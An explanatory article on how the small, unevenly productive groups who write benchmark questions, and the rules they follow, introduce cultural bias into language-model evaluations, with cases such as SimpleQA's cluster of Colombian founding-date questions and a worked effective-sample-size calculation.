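# Cultural bias in hand-written benchmark questions for language models

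## Benchmark questions and the people who write them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. People write many of the questions by hand, drawing on what they and those around them know, such as their own schools, laws, holidays, television and turns of phrase. A benchmark is culturally biased when its questions and accepted answers fit some places and communities much better than others.

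### Items, answer keys and scores

Each question in a benchmark, with its accepted answer, is an item, and the accepted answers together form the answer key. In an invented example, the question is "In which month does the school year begin?" and the accepted answer is "September". A model earns a point for replying "September" but not for replying "April". If its replies match the key on 150 of 200 items, its accuracy is 75%. A Japanese pupil, whose school year starts in April, would lose the point on this item, and the accuracy score would not show why.

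Programs usually mark the replies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where a reply must match the key to count. Questions with freer answers need more elaborate keys. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of knowledge about Poland in which every question has conditions requiring certain words to appear in the reply, to be absent, or to come in a given order. A reply earns one point if it meets all the conditions and zero otherwise. The question writers can list alternative wordings, but a correct reply may still score zero if they didn't think of its wording.

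### Where items come from

More benchmarks use new hand-written items than items from any other source. Bean and colleagues found them in 43.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Items from older benchmarks appeared in 42.6%, items from exams and other existing material in 38.2%, and items generated by a language model in 31.2%. The shares overlap because only about a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source.

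A benchmark may have very few writers. Dadas and colleagues, four researchers at one institute in Warsaw, compiled 600 hand-written questions, a hundred in each of six categories ranging from history to vocabulary. Five linguists from the American University of Beirut wrote all 150 items of *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic language skills. Five writers from one university may be enough to cover rules of grammar that educated speakers share, but they would leave out a great deal about food, law or festivals across the Arabic-speaking countries. Writers can also return to the same theme many times, as some did for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions.

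Researchers can extend a test to languages they do not speak by hiring annotators. For *CaLMQA*, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 native speakers on a freelancing site to write questions in twelve languages with little presence on the web, including Fijian, Kirundi and Wolof. Without these writers, the test would have had no questions in those languages. Each writer passed a paid comprehension test and then earned between $0.65 and $1.00 per question. The whole set of 548 questions cost $833. One to three people wrote for each language, and Tongan got only ten questions, too few to cover Tongan life.

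An open call for volunteers can bring in many more people. SEACrowd, a community project on Southeast Asian languages, had more than 400 contributors from the region, according to *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Such a call still draws only people who hear about it and have time to contribute.

Some benchmarks reuse exam questions, which were written and checked for another purpose. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers 57 subjects. Its compilers used English-language sources (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024, *Global MMLU*), and several of its subjects, including US history and US law, are specific to the United States. How much local knowledge an exam requires depends on what the examiners wanted to test. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared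 several tests from the Nordic and Baltic countries. They found that local or cultural knowledge was needed for 14.3% of the items in a set of Swedish university-entrance and professional licensing questions, and for 95.4% of those in the Danish citizenship and residence tests. A language model, GPT-5.2, labelled the items, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.6% of a 500-item sample.

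Web forums supply questions that people asked because they wanted to know the answer. Arora and colleagues took 923 questions in eleven languages from such sites. Paid workers chose the sites and picked out suitable questions. Questions collected this way reflect the people who use the forum. AlKhamissi and colleagues observe that many cultural benchmarks draw on Reddit, X and Wikipedia, which mostly reflect Western, male, urban and digitally literate users.

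Translating a benchmark changes its language but not its subjects, so an Estonian version of MMLU still contains questions on US law. Yet researchers routinely machine-translate MMLU into dozens of languages and treat the results as if speakers of those languages had written them. Thellmann and colleagues found that this practice was still widespread in 2026.

When a model writes the questions, people make their choices before and after that step instead. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests what models know about teaching children to read in various languages. A model drafted its questions from source documents. The developers then used ten models' answers to drop questions that every model got right and to favour those that best separated strong models from weak ones. A linguist or first-language speaker reviewed every remaining question. The final questions still depend on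 which documents exist for a language and on who does the reviewing.

### Bias in the model, in the questions and in the answer key

People use the word "bias" for faults in a model and for faults in a test. Model bias means that the model's answers favor some cultures over others, for example when a user asks about the school year without naming a country and the model answers as if the year starts in September. *DiSCo* (2026) defines one kind of model bias exactly. It presents the model with an everyday situation and one plausible option from each of several cultures. An unbiased model would pick each culture's option equally often, so a fifth of the time if there are five cultures, and the bias is the distance from that even split.

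A benchmark can be biased in its choice of questions or in its answer key. If forty items are about schools in France and none are about schools in Kenya, a model's knowledge of Kenyan schools cannot affect its score, even when every accepted answer is correct. An answer key is biased when a question makes sense everywhere but its accepted answer holds only in some places. An example is a question about when the school year starts that names no country and has "September" as its accepted answer. The key for Moral Scenarios, a group of MMLU items, is also tied to one country, but Singh and colleagues noticed that the instructions specify judgement by "moral standards in the US", so a model can at least take that condition into account.

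A benchmark can be culturally biased in its choice of questions and in its answer key, separately from any bias in the model being tested. The two biases can hide each other. If a model's answer and the answer key both assume a European school calendar, the answer is marked correct and the score reveals neither bias. A model that answers correctly for Japan may be marked wrong on the same question.

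Benchmarks that test models for bias have this problem too. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested 13 models for political bias and other behaviours, first with scenarios with no particular cultural setting and then with scenarios set in a range of countries. The first set picked up Western divisions, such as the American one between conservatives and progressives. Non-Western settings brought out biases on religious and colonial questions that had not appeared in the first set. So the bias researchers find in a model depends partly on the questions they thought to ask. *Lost in Translation* (2026) addresses a related problem using measurement invariance, the principle from psychological testing that scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. A translated bias test may not meet this condition, since a stereotype familiar in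 one country can mean little in another.

### Culturally specific and culturally agnostic items

An item is culturally specific if its answer depends on knowing a particular place, community, custom or dialect. It is culturally agnostic if its writer meant it to be answerable without such knowledge. MMLU contains both. In one accounting item, test-takers must say how an implied warranty of fitness arises under the Sales Article of the "UCC". This is the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American commercial law, and it is the question's only reference to the United States. In a statistics item, a factory checks the diameter of its ball bearings every morning, and test-takers must identify the consequence of a Type II error, the failure to notice a real fault. The answer, that the machine keeps making bearings of the wrong size, does not depend on the country.

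Singh and colleagues had at least three annotators review each of 2,850 MMLU items, fifty from each subject. They labelled an item "culturally sensitive" when at least half of its annotators agreed that it required cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge. The label applied to 28% of the sample. The share was 68% in the humanities and around 3% in science and mathematics, so the amount of local knowledge a test requires depends largely on its mix of subjects.

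Separating the two kinds takes judgement. The guidance for these annotators treated miles and pounds as regional knowledge and Hume's philosophy as Western cultural knowledge. It treated the rules of soccer as universal because they are the same everywhere, though someone who has never followed the game might disagree. Arora and colleagues instead counted a question as culturally specific if only people from the cultures associated with its language would ask it, or if they would be the most likely to. A question in Finnish about how much snow a flat roof can bear would probably count as culturally specific under that definition, although answering it requires only physics. The shares of "cultural" questions in different studies are therefore directly comparable only if the studies use the same definition.

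### Four senses of culture

In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Researchers instead defined it implicitly through the datasets they used, for example as food or moral values, depending on what the questions asked about. The people who choose a benchmark's questions therefore also decide what counts as culture in its score, usually without saying so.

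AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks closely and sorted their treatments of culture into four senses. One is culture as knowledge, meaning facts and traditions that a model can recall, such as what people in a given region put in their tea. CulturalBench, a set of human-written questions about many regions, treats culture this way. Another is culture as preference, meaning shared attitudes and values, which researchers usually take from surveys or from the pooled judgements of annotators. A question of this type might ask whether it is rude to refuse a second cup of tea. NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries, is a benchmark of this kind.

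Culture as dynamics is what people do with shared meanings in a particular situation. If a guest refuses a drink twice and the host keeps pouring, whether the guest meant the refusal depends on who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. This makes a fixed answer key hard to write. CuLEmo, a benchmark on recognising emotions across cultures, falls under this sense. The fourth sense, culture as bias, concerns stereotypes and the harm they do, such as when a model assumes that a rude guest is a foreigner. BBQ, a question-answering test for social stereotypes, is the standard example. Some benchmarks fit more than one sense. AlKhamissi and colleagues place BLEnD, which asks about everyday life in 16 regions, under both knowledge and dynamics.

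Most prominent benchmarks mainly test knowledge and preferences. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that this reduces culture to static facts and attitudes that fit into a survey, and they criticise treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole culture. Their criticism has merit, but most of the evidence on how question writers shape a test concerns knowledge, because a factual question usually has a subject and a place that other people can identify and count, and an accepted answer they can check. Findings about such questions do not necessarily apply to values or to behaviour in conversation.

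### How people read the scores

A test of American school life would do no harm if everybody read it as one, but readers usually want to know something broader. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation (February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and it carries more uncertainty because the set is only a sample from that universe. Because the universe includes only similar questions, a margin of error can account for chance in which American school questions were chosen, but not for the absence of questions about Kenyan schools.

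Benchmark makers' sampling methods give little assurance on this point. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took all their items from whatever datasets were readily available, and another 27.0% took some of their items this way. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of possible tasks.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how developers and regulators use evaluations of a model's capabilities to decide whether a system is safe to release, and how organisations use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) names procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of such results. Governments also publish their own scores. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025), a US government centre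 assessed a Chinese model under several headings. For "Science and Knowledge" it used three benchmarks, including a harder descendant of MMLU and a translation of MMLU into other languages. The word "Knowledge" in that heading could lead readers to read too much into the scores. The centre's overall verdict, that the model was the most capable from China but behind the leading American ones, also drew on tests of programming, cybersecurity and mathematics, where local knowledge matters much less.

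Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks for identifying the most powerful models "should be strong predictors of generality" (*Recital 111*, AI Act Service Desk). To achieve this, a study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a diverse set of existing benchmarks into a single measure of capability, using a statistical method that extracts what their scores have in common. A set that covers many skills would not necessarily cover many places, and if its benchmarks share a cultural slant, the combined measure may well inherit it.

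Dadas and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models usually did well on earlier Polish benchmarks, which tested mainly general knowledge and standard language tasks and often included translations of English tests. They tested the model versions available at the end of 2024 on their own questions about Poland and its language. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 39% correctly, while Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model with extra training on Polish text, answered 62%. A Polish firm that used the earlier benchmarks to choose a model for talking to customers about Polish life could have picked the larger, less suitable one.

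## How a small group of writers narrows the range of topics

Benchmark makers rarely decide the full mix of topics in advance. They recruit writers, each writer thinks of topics one question at a time, and reviewers reject some of the questions. The range of topics can narrow at every stage, even when everyone wants a varied test.

### From recruitment to the finished set

Researchers recruit question writers through whatever channels are available to them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Of those 100, 53 had used the platform Prolific and 47 had used Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Such platforms, like open calls for volunteers, reach only people who know of them. Some other projects, such as Global PIQA, a commonsense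 test in many languages, recruit writers within the research community.

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that the number of people available on Prolific limited *CulturalBench*, their test covering 45 countries and regions. They included only places with at least ten active people on the platform, and they found fewer than thirty for Bangladesh. In some regions the recruits were also very young. In the North African group, 69% were under 30, 53% were students, and fewer than 1% were 60 or over. Older people would probably write different questions from students about topics such as weddings.

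Some recruits contribute far more than others. *Aya Dataset* (2024) documents this for a volunteer project that collected training examples, rather than benchmark questions, in many languages. In twelve of the languages, the five most active contributors supplied all the examples, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single volunteer did.

Each writer then has to think of something to ask, and people tend to rely on whatever is easiest to recall, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) illustrates it with a classic experiment in which most people wrongly said that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K are easier to recall. A person writing about home will likewise think first of what is vivid or recent. Chiu and colleagues encouraged this by asking writers to think of scenes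 from their own lives, such as Singaporeans leaving a packet of tissues on a table to reserve it.

A writer may reuse the form of a question they have already written. Malaviya and colleagues give "what year did [event] happen?" as a typical pattern. They note that a writer may repeat it because they are paying little attention or because they have found an approach that works.

Paying writers per question can encourage them to repeat themselves. If a company pays $2 for each accepted question, a writer who spends twenty minutes researching a new subject for each one earns $6 an hour, while a writer who spends five minutes filling in a familiar pattern earns $24. Authorship credit can have the same effect if a project offers it to anyone who supplies a minimum number of questions.

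Review removes some kinds of questions more than others. Chiu and colleagues started with more than 3,600 questions, dropped those with no link to a particular region, and showed each remaining question to five people from the relevant region. They kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696. This rule tends to remove questions about customs that only part of a country knows. People in England could not answer questions about Welsh customs, for instance, so the team sent such questions to people in Wales for a second vote. It could do this for groups within the United Kingdom and the United States, but Prolific had no way to select people by region or community in most other countries, so a question about a custom of one Indonesian island would not have had a second vote.

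### How the writers' choices add up

A simple model shows how these stages combine. Suppose that writer i produces a share wᵢ of all the items and chooses a given topic with probability pᵢ. The topic's expected share of the benchmark is the sum over all k writers:

expected share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose nine of ten writers choose football 2% of the time, and the tenth, a fan, chooses it 40% of the time. If each writes a tenth of the items, football's expected share is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%. If the fan writes 55% of the items and the others divide the rest, the expected share rises to 0.45 × 2% + 0.55 × 40%, or about 23%, even though no writer's interests have changed.

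Such lopsided contributions have been common for years. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained the writers' identities for three datasets: OpenBookQA, which contains science questions; CommonsenseQA, which contains questions about everyday knowledge; and MNLI, which contains sentence pairs for which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

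| Dataset | Items | Writers | Written by the busiest writer | Written by the five busiest | Equivalent number of equally busy writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% | at most 12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17% | 70% | at most 10 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 10% | 22% | at most 67 |

The last column is calculated from the shares that Geva and colleagues report. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which equals the number of writers when all of them write the same amount and falls as a few write a larger share. Geva and colleagues list individual shares only for the five busiest writers, and the calculation assumes that the others wrote equal amounts, so the true figures are lower. On this measure, CommonsenseQA, with 132 writers, was about as concentrated as a dataset written in equal parts by ten people.

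One remedy is to limit the number of questions per writer, which changes the w's in the model, and another is to recruit different people, which changes the p's. If all ten writers in the football example were fans, dividing the work evenly would make no difference.

### SimpleQA and the Colombian municipalities

SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, is the clearest example of a theme taking up too much of a benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) lists diversity among the project's aims and mentions topics from science and technology to television and video games. OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions with answers. It has not said how many it hired or how it paid them.

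*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how trainers wrote and checked benchmark questions. A trainer wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page supporting the answer. The trainer then read four answers from OpenAI's models. If all four were right, the question was too easy and the trainer had to write another. OpenAI used ChatGPT to check for breaches of the rules, such as a missing unit or a second possible answer. Another trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

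These checks all applied to one question at a time, and nothing in the procedure compared a new question with those already in the set. The researchers sorted the questions into topics, again with ChatGPT, only once they had them all. The topics were broad, and the largest, science and technology, had 858 questions. A chart of ten or so topics this broad looks varied even if a hundred questions under one of them are nearly identical.

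Colombian municipalities suited this procedure well. A municipality usually has one official founding date, which doesn't change and can be found on web pages, but the models of 2024 often got it wrong. Colombia has more than a thousand municipalities, so a trainer who had written one acceptable question could write another by changing the name.

While preparing *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, at Google, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found 119 questions of this kind, 2.7% of the original set. One asks when Tipacoque became a municipality (28 November 1968), another when people founded Motavita (1816). They also found eight questions about the codes of India's Regional Transport Offices and seven that ask in which episode of the cartoon *South Park* something happens. These two clusters are small, about 0.2% of the set each, but several people are unlikely to have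 independently chosen to ask for the transport codes of Phek district in Nagaland and Androth in Lakshadweep. Many questions also shared sources. Allowing only one question per source page removed 28.5% of the items.

A year later Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited the whole set and counted 128 questions on Colombia. Of these, 117 ask for founding dates, close to the earlier count of 119. They also counted 362 questions that refer to the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Colombian founding dates make up almost a third of those. Measuring SimpleQA's reach by counting countries would therefore greatly overstate how much knowledge of Latin America it tests.

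Haas and colleagues write that similar questions "often seem to stem from the same human rater", and they note that OpenAI released no identifiers for its trainers. They suspect that badly designed incentives caused the repetition. Zahra and colleagues are more definite and write that their analysis traces the founding-date questions to one contributor, although elsewhere they credit Haas and colleagues with documenting the single writer. Without identifiers, the attribution rests on the similarity of the questions. The inference is plausible, but two trainers who shared an idea would have produced much the same pattern.

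Zahra and colleagues found 159 source links to non-English Wikipedia pages, 72 of which lead to Spanish entries on Colombian municipalities. Someone who worked on these questions could probably read Spanish. It might have been the question writer or a trainer who checked the questions, since both supplied links.

Under the model, one trainer could account for the whole cluster of founding-date questions, even if no other trainer wrote about Colombia. That trainer could have written 2.75% of SimpleQA, all of it on founding dates, or 5.5%, with half of it on founding dates.

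### A limit on each writer: CulturalBench

To keep a few writers from narrowing the range of topics, Chiu and colleagues capped each CulturalBench writer at three to seven questions, depending on how many people were available in the region. A writer preoccupied with one topic could therefore write at most seven of the 1,696 questions, or 0.4%.

Many cultural benchmarks start from a list of subjects such as dining or greetings. Chiu and colleagues left the choice of topic open to find out what people would raise without such a list. GPT-4o then sorted the questions into 17 topics. The mix of topics varied by country, with food accounting for 14 of the 36 Italian questions (38.9%) and religion for 10 of the 42 Israeli ones (23.8%). Chiu and colleagues take the differences as evidence that free choice captures what is distinctive about each place.

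That may be right, but there are too few questions to establish it. Even if the 36 Italian questions were drawn independently from everything Italians might ask, the true share about food could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. For religion in Israel, the range is about 13% to 39%. The questions are also not independent, because each writer could contribute up to seven. The 14 Italian questions about food could therefore have come from as few as two people.

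There are other explanations besides chance. The writers knew they were explaining their culture to a machine built abroad, and people in that position may pick what foreigners associate with their country. The vote could also have favored uncontroversial topics, because five Italians are more likely to agree about when to drink a cappuccino than about politics. The makeup of the pool matters too. Of the people Chiu and colleagues recruited in Southern Europe, 47% were students and 2.5% were 60 or over. Chiu and colleagues warn that the perspectives of the people available on Prolific may skew the benchmark.

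Knowing how many different Italians chose food would help show whether the emphasis reflects Italian culture or this particular group of writers. So would questions from a second group recruited another way, such as through local libraries. If about two-fifths of those questions were also about food, the case for a real cultural difference would be much stronger, at least in what Italians choose to tell others.

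Designers can also set the balance of topics themselves. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of 1,064 questions, groups its items under five headings, such as "Social Norms and Customs", each with between 17% and 25% of the total. Grouping questions this way can keep food from crowding out other topics, but writers still choose which customs to ask about. They could fill a heading with questions about one region's weddings, just as they could fill a geography heading with founding dates.

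### Experiments on writer effects

SimpleQA suggests that individual writers influence a dataset, but it can't prove this without knowing who wrote each question. Geva and colleagues had that information for the data they studied, and ran three experiments with BERT, a small language model from 2018 that must be trained on examples of each task.

They first trained BERT with and without a label identifying the writer of each item. Adding the label raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and by less than two points on CommonsenseQA and MNLI, although the gain on CommonsenseQA may have been due to chance. They then tested whether BERT could identify the writers who had contributed the most items from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, its scores for the top five writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and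 below 0.5 for the writers of MNLI.

In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues trained BERT on items by most of the writers and tested it on items by five others. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was lower than with a random split of the same size in all five trials, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI it was lower in some trials and higher in others. The lower scores might only mean that the unfamiliar writers wrote harder items. To check, the researchers took each of the most prolific writers in turn and moved up to 30% of that writer's items into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so unfamiliarity with the writer's habits caused much of the difficulty. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, perhaps because that dataset is so large and its items are spread more evenly among writers.

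These results are strong evidence that people write in recognisable ways, but only indirect evidence about topics. Researchers gave each OpenBookQA writer a science fact to start from and each CommonsenseQA writer a pair of concepts, so much of what BERT learned was probably phrasing. The size of the drop also reflects the testing methods of the time, because researchers now usually test a model without first training it on items from the same benchmark.

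Malaviya and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 1,225 reading questions by 73 crowdworkers. They describe the result as a replication, which their figures hardly support. Models trained on a random group of writers and tested on the rest scored between 86.6% and 88.6%, and models trained on a random mixture of everybody's questions scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. Scores dropped more clearly, to between 83.4% and 87.3%, when the training questions came from the writers who took the most shortcuts, for example by copying from the passage or spending little time. These scores were below those for the random groups of writers on six of the seven measures of shortcut-taking. Malaviya and colleagues had asked each person to stop after 32 questions, so nobody could dominate their data as one writer dominated OpenBookQA. That may be why testing on new writers made almost no difference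 when the training writers were chosen at random.

### How many independent items a benchmark contains

If items by the same writer resemble each other, a benchmark holds less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their standard correction, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, attribute to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the effective number of independent items:

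effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of items, m is the number of items per writer, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two items by the same writer. The effective number of items is n when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of writers when ρ is 1, because each writer's items then count as one.

If each item is scored 1 when it is about food and 0 when it is not, then ρ, the correlation between two items by the same writer, is the variance of the writers' probabilities of choosing food divided by P(1 − P), where P is their average probability. With a P of 10% and a ρ of 0.05, the variance is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045, so the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. Most writers would choose food between 3% and 17% of the time. A ρ of 0.05 therefore describes ordinary differences in taste, which are much weaker than a fixation on a narrow subject such as Colombian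 municipalities.

Small correlations matter a lot when each person writes many items. The next table applies the formula to an invented benchmark of 600 items with ρ = 0.05. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a topic whose true share is 10%.

| Writers | Items per writer | Effective number of items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 71 | ±7 points |
| 12 | 50 | 174 | ±4.5 points |
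| 40 | 15 | 353 | ±3.1 points |
| 120 | 5 | 500 | ±2.6 points |

The 600 items from four writers provide about as much information as 71 independent items. More items from the same writers would add little, because the effective number of items cannot exceed the number of writers divided by ρ, here 4 / 0.05 = 80. Even 6,000 items would raise it only to 79.

The formula assumes that everyone writes the same number of items. When a few people write most of them, m has to be a weighted average that counts prolific writers more heavily (n times the sum of the squared shares). With OpenBookQA's distribution of work and the same invented ρ, 5,457 items would count as about 240 at most, compared with 1,300 if its 84 writers had contributed equally.

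The correction applies to what NIST calls generalized accuracy, not to accuracy on these 600 questions. The effective number also depends on the quantity measured. Two questions by one writer may be on unrelated topics but similarly hard, so ρ for a model's score can differ from ρ for food.

A benchmark with a high effective number can still be unrepresentative. The formula measures only how much a topic's share would vary if researchers recruited again from the same pool. If the 120 writers in the last row were all students at one university, their average interests would be known quite precisely but could still be far from those of the country. A group of only four writers might happen to match the country closely.

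Clustering can have much stronger effects in real benchmarks than in the invented one, although the known cases do not involve writers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in a score, with and without allowing for related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and allowing for this clustering made its standard error 3.05 times as large. The effective number of questions shrinks with the square of that ratio, so DROP's questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

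Treating writers as clusters extends Miller's method, but it is less reliable when there are few writers, which is when it would be most useful. Didenko and colleagues give about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, below which the corrected errors tend to be too small. Software such as *evalci* (2026) estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random, but four writers allow only 35 different draws. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) demonstrates that the usual correction can fail on small clustered tests and proposes a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. All these methods require information about which items belong to the same cluster. Malaviya and colleagues recommend that dataset makers release writer labels for this kind of analysis, and an anonymous number for each trainer would have settled the question of the Colombian municipalities.

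Chatbots may now also be weakening the assumption that different writers work independently. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed workers using language models, and 14 of those 44 had noticed because several workers gave very similar answers. Asked about the effects on research, 24 of 127 respondents described the resulting text as more homogeneous. These are impressions, and language model use cannot yet be detected reliably. But if 120 people ask the same chatbot for ideas about Nigerian customs, their questions may resemble each other as much as if a few people had written them all, and a limit of five questions each would not prevent this.

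## How writing rules favour some kinds of knowledge

The same people would write different questions if they were given different instructions, and even the sample questions in the instructions have an effect. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the samples shown to crowdworkers with the items the crowdworkers then wrote for 14 English-language benchmarks. On average, a single pattern of wording covered 73% of the samples and about 60% of the finished items. In Quoref, a reading test, 36% of the samples asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words, and so did nearly 60% of the items. To check whether the task itself called for that wording, Parmar and colleagues looked at questions collected without any samples for Quoref and one other benchmark, and found that the main pattern was much rarer.

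Rules about which questions are acceptable can exclude whole kinds of knowledge. Four such rules are that a question must have one indisputable answer, a written source must support that answer, anyone raised in the place would know it, and current chatbots get the question wrong. SimpleQA's writers had to follow all of these except the one about common knowledge. The writers of Tuguesice-PT, a Portuguese benchmark described in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026), had to follow all except the one about written sources.

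### One indisputable answer

Wei and colleagues did not let SimpleQA's question writers ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. They had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead, which makes marking reliable. When the researchers read 300 replies that ChatGPT had marked, they disagreed with only two of the marks.

SimpleQA's rules favour facts with a standard form, such as dates and names. Dates make up 32.8% of its answers, people 24.1%, numbers 15.3% and places 9.9%. Customs rarely fit the rules, because people in the same town do things differently. Writers for BLEnD, a test of everyday life in many regions, were given nearly the opposite instruction. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) restates it as avoiding purely factual questions, and gives as a typical good question when people in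 a region usually have dinner. SimpleQA's rules would exclude that question, whereas BLEnD can accept several answers to it.

Short answers can still be marked wrongly. Tuguesice-PT counts a reply as correct if the accepted answer appears anywhere in it. One of its example questions asks how many World Cups the national soccer team has won, and Portugal's men have won none. If the answer key has the digit 0, a model that lists Brazil's wins instead, including 1970 and 2002, would get the point because those years contain a 0.

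### A written source

Wikipedia is a web source for about four-fifths of SimpleQA's questions, and Fandom, a site where fans write about films, games and television, is one for about a tenth. With a link to the source, a second person who knows nothing about the subject can check the answer, and researchers can settle a dispute years later.

Requiring a web link to support each answer tends to exclude knowledge that few people have written down. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of what people eat on birthdays, which spices they use and which instruments young people play. Everyone in a place may know these things even though an online source for them is hard to find. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 296 questions from community sources for *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, a test of Igbo culture in southern Nigeria. One question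 asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Native speakers checked every question, and the team changed or removed those the speakers could not agree on. The speakers' agreement replaces the web link as support for an answer, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

Branco and colleagues object to written sources for a different reason. They argue that every model learns from the web, so questions about well-documented facts cannot separate a model that suits a culture from one that doesn't. They list several cultural tests on which the best models scored above 70% from the start. But models can struggle to recall facts that are on the web. GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, although nearly all the correct answers are on public web pages. Branco and colleagues' own example questions ask for the year of the republican revolution and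 the name of the first king, which any encyclopedia of Portugal contains. If such questions are hard for chatbots, it is probably not because the facts are obscure.

### What anyone raised in the place would know

Branco and colleagues require the answer to be familiar to anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal. They accept "Who was the first king?" and reject a question about the founder of the newspaper *Diário de Notícias*. This rule keeps out specialist trivia, which is common in SimpleQA. One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, which few engineers could answer without looking it up.

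Knowledge shared by an entire country comes largely from school, national news and major sports. The rule therefore excludes a festival on one island of the Azores and the cooking of Cape Verdean families in Lisbon, though both are part of life in Portugal. It also requires writers to judge what strangers know, and most people judge that by their friends and classmates. Branco and colleagues had a separate team check the questions, but they report no trial in which other Portuguese people tried to answer them. A simple trial would give the questions to a hundred people of different ages and regions, and any question that many of them missed would break the rule.

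### Questions that chatbots get wrong

Benchmark makers look for questions that chatbots get wrong because older tests have become too easy. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, note that leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU. For their own test of 2,500 academic questions, they tried each question on leading models before submission and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Under the softer rule for Tuguesice-PT, ChatGPT and similar models should "ideally" give the wrong answer. Branco and colleagues do not report how many questions met this rule.

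This filter lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because it counts a correct answer to them as a failure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and, if no model matches a wrong key, none of the faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. This share grows as models improve, and would exceed half if models correctly answered 95% of the sound questions.

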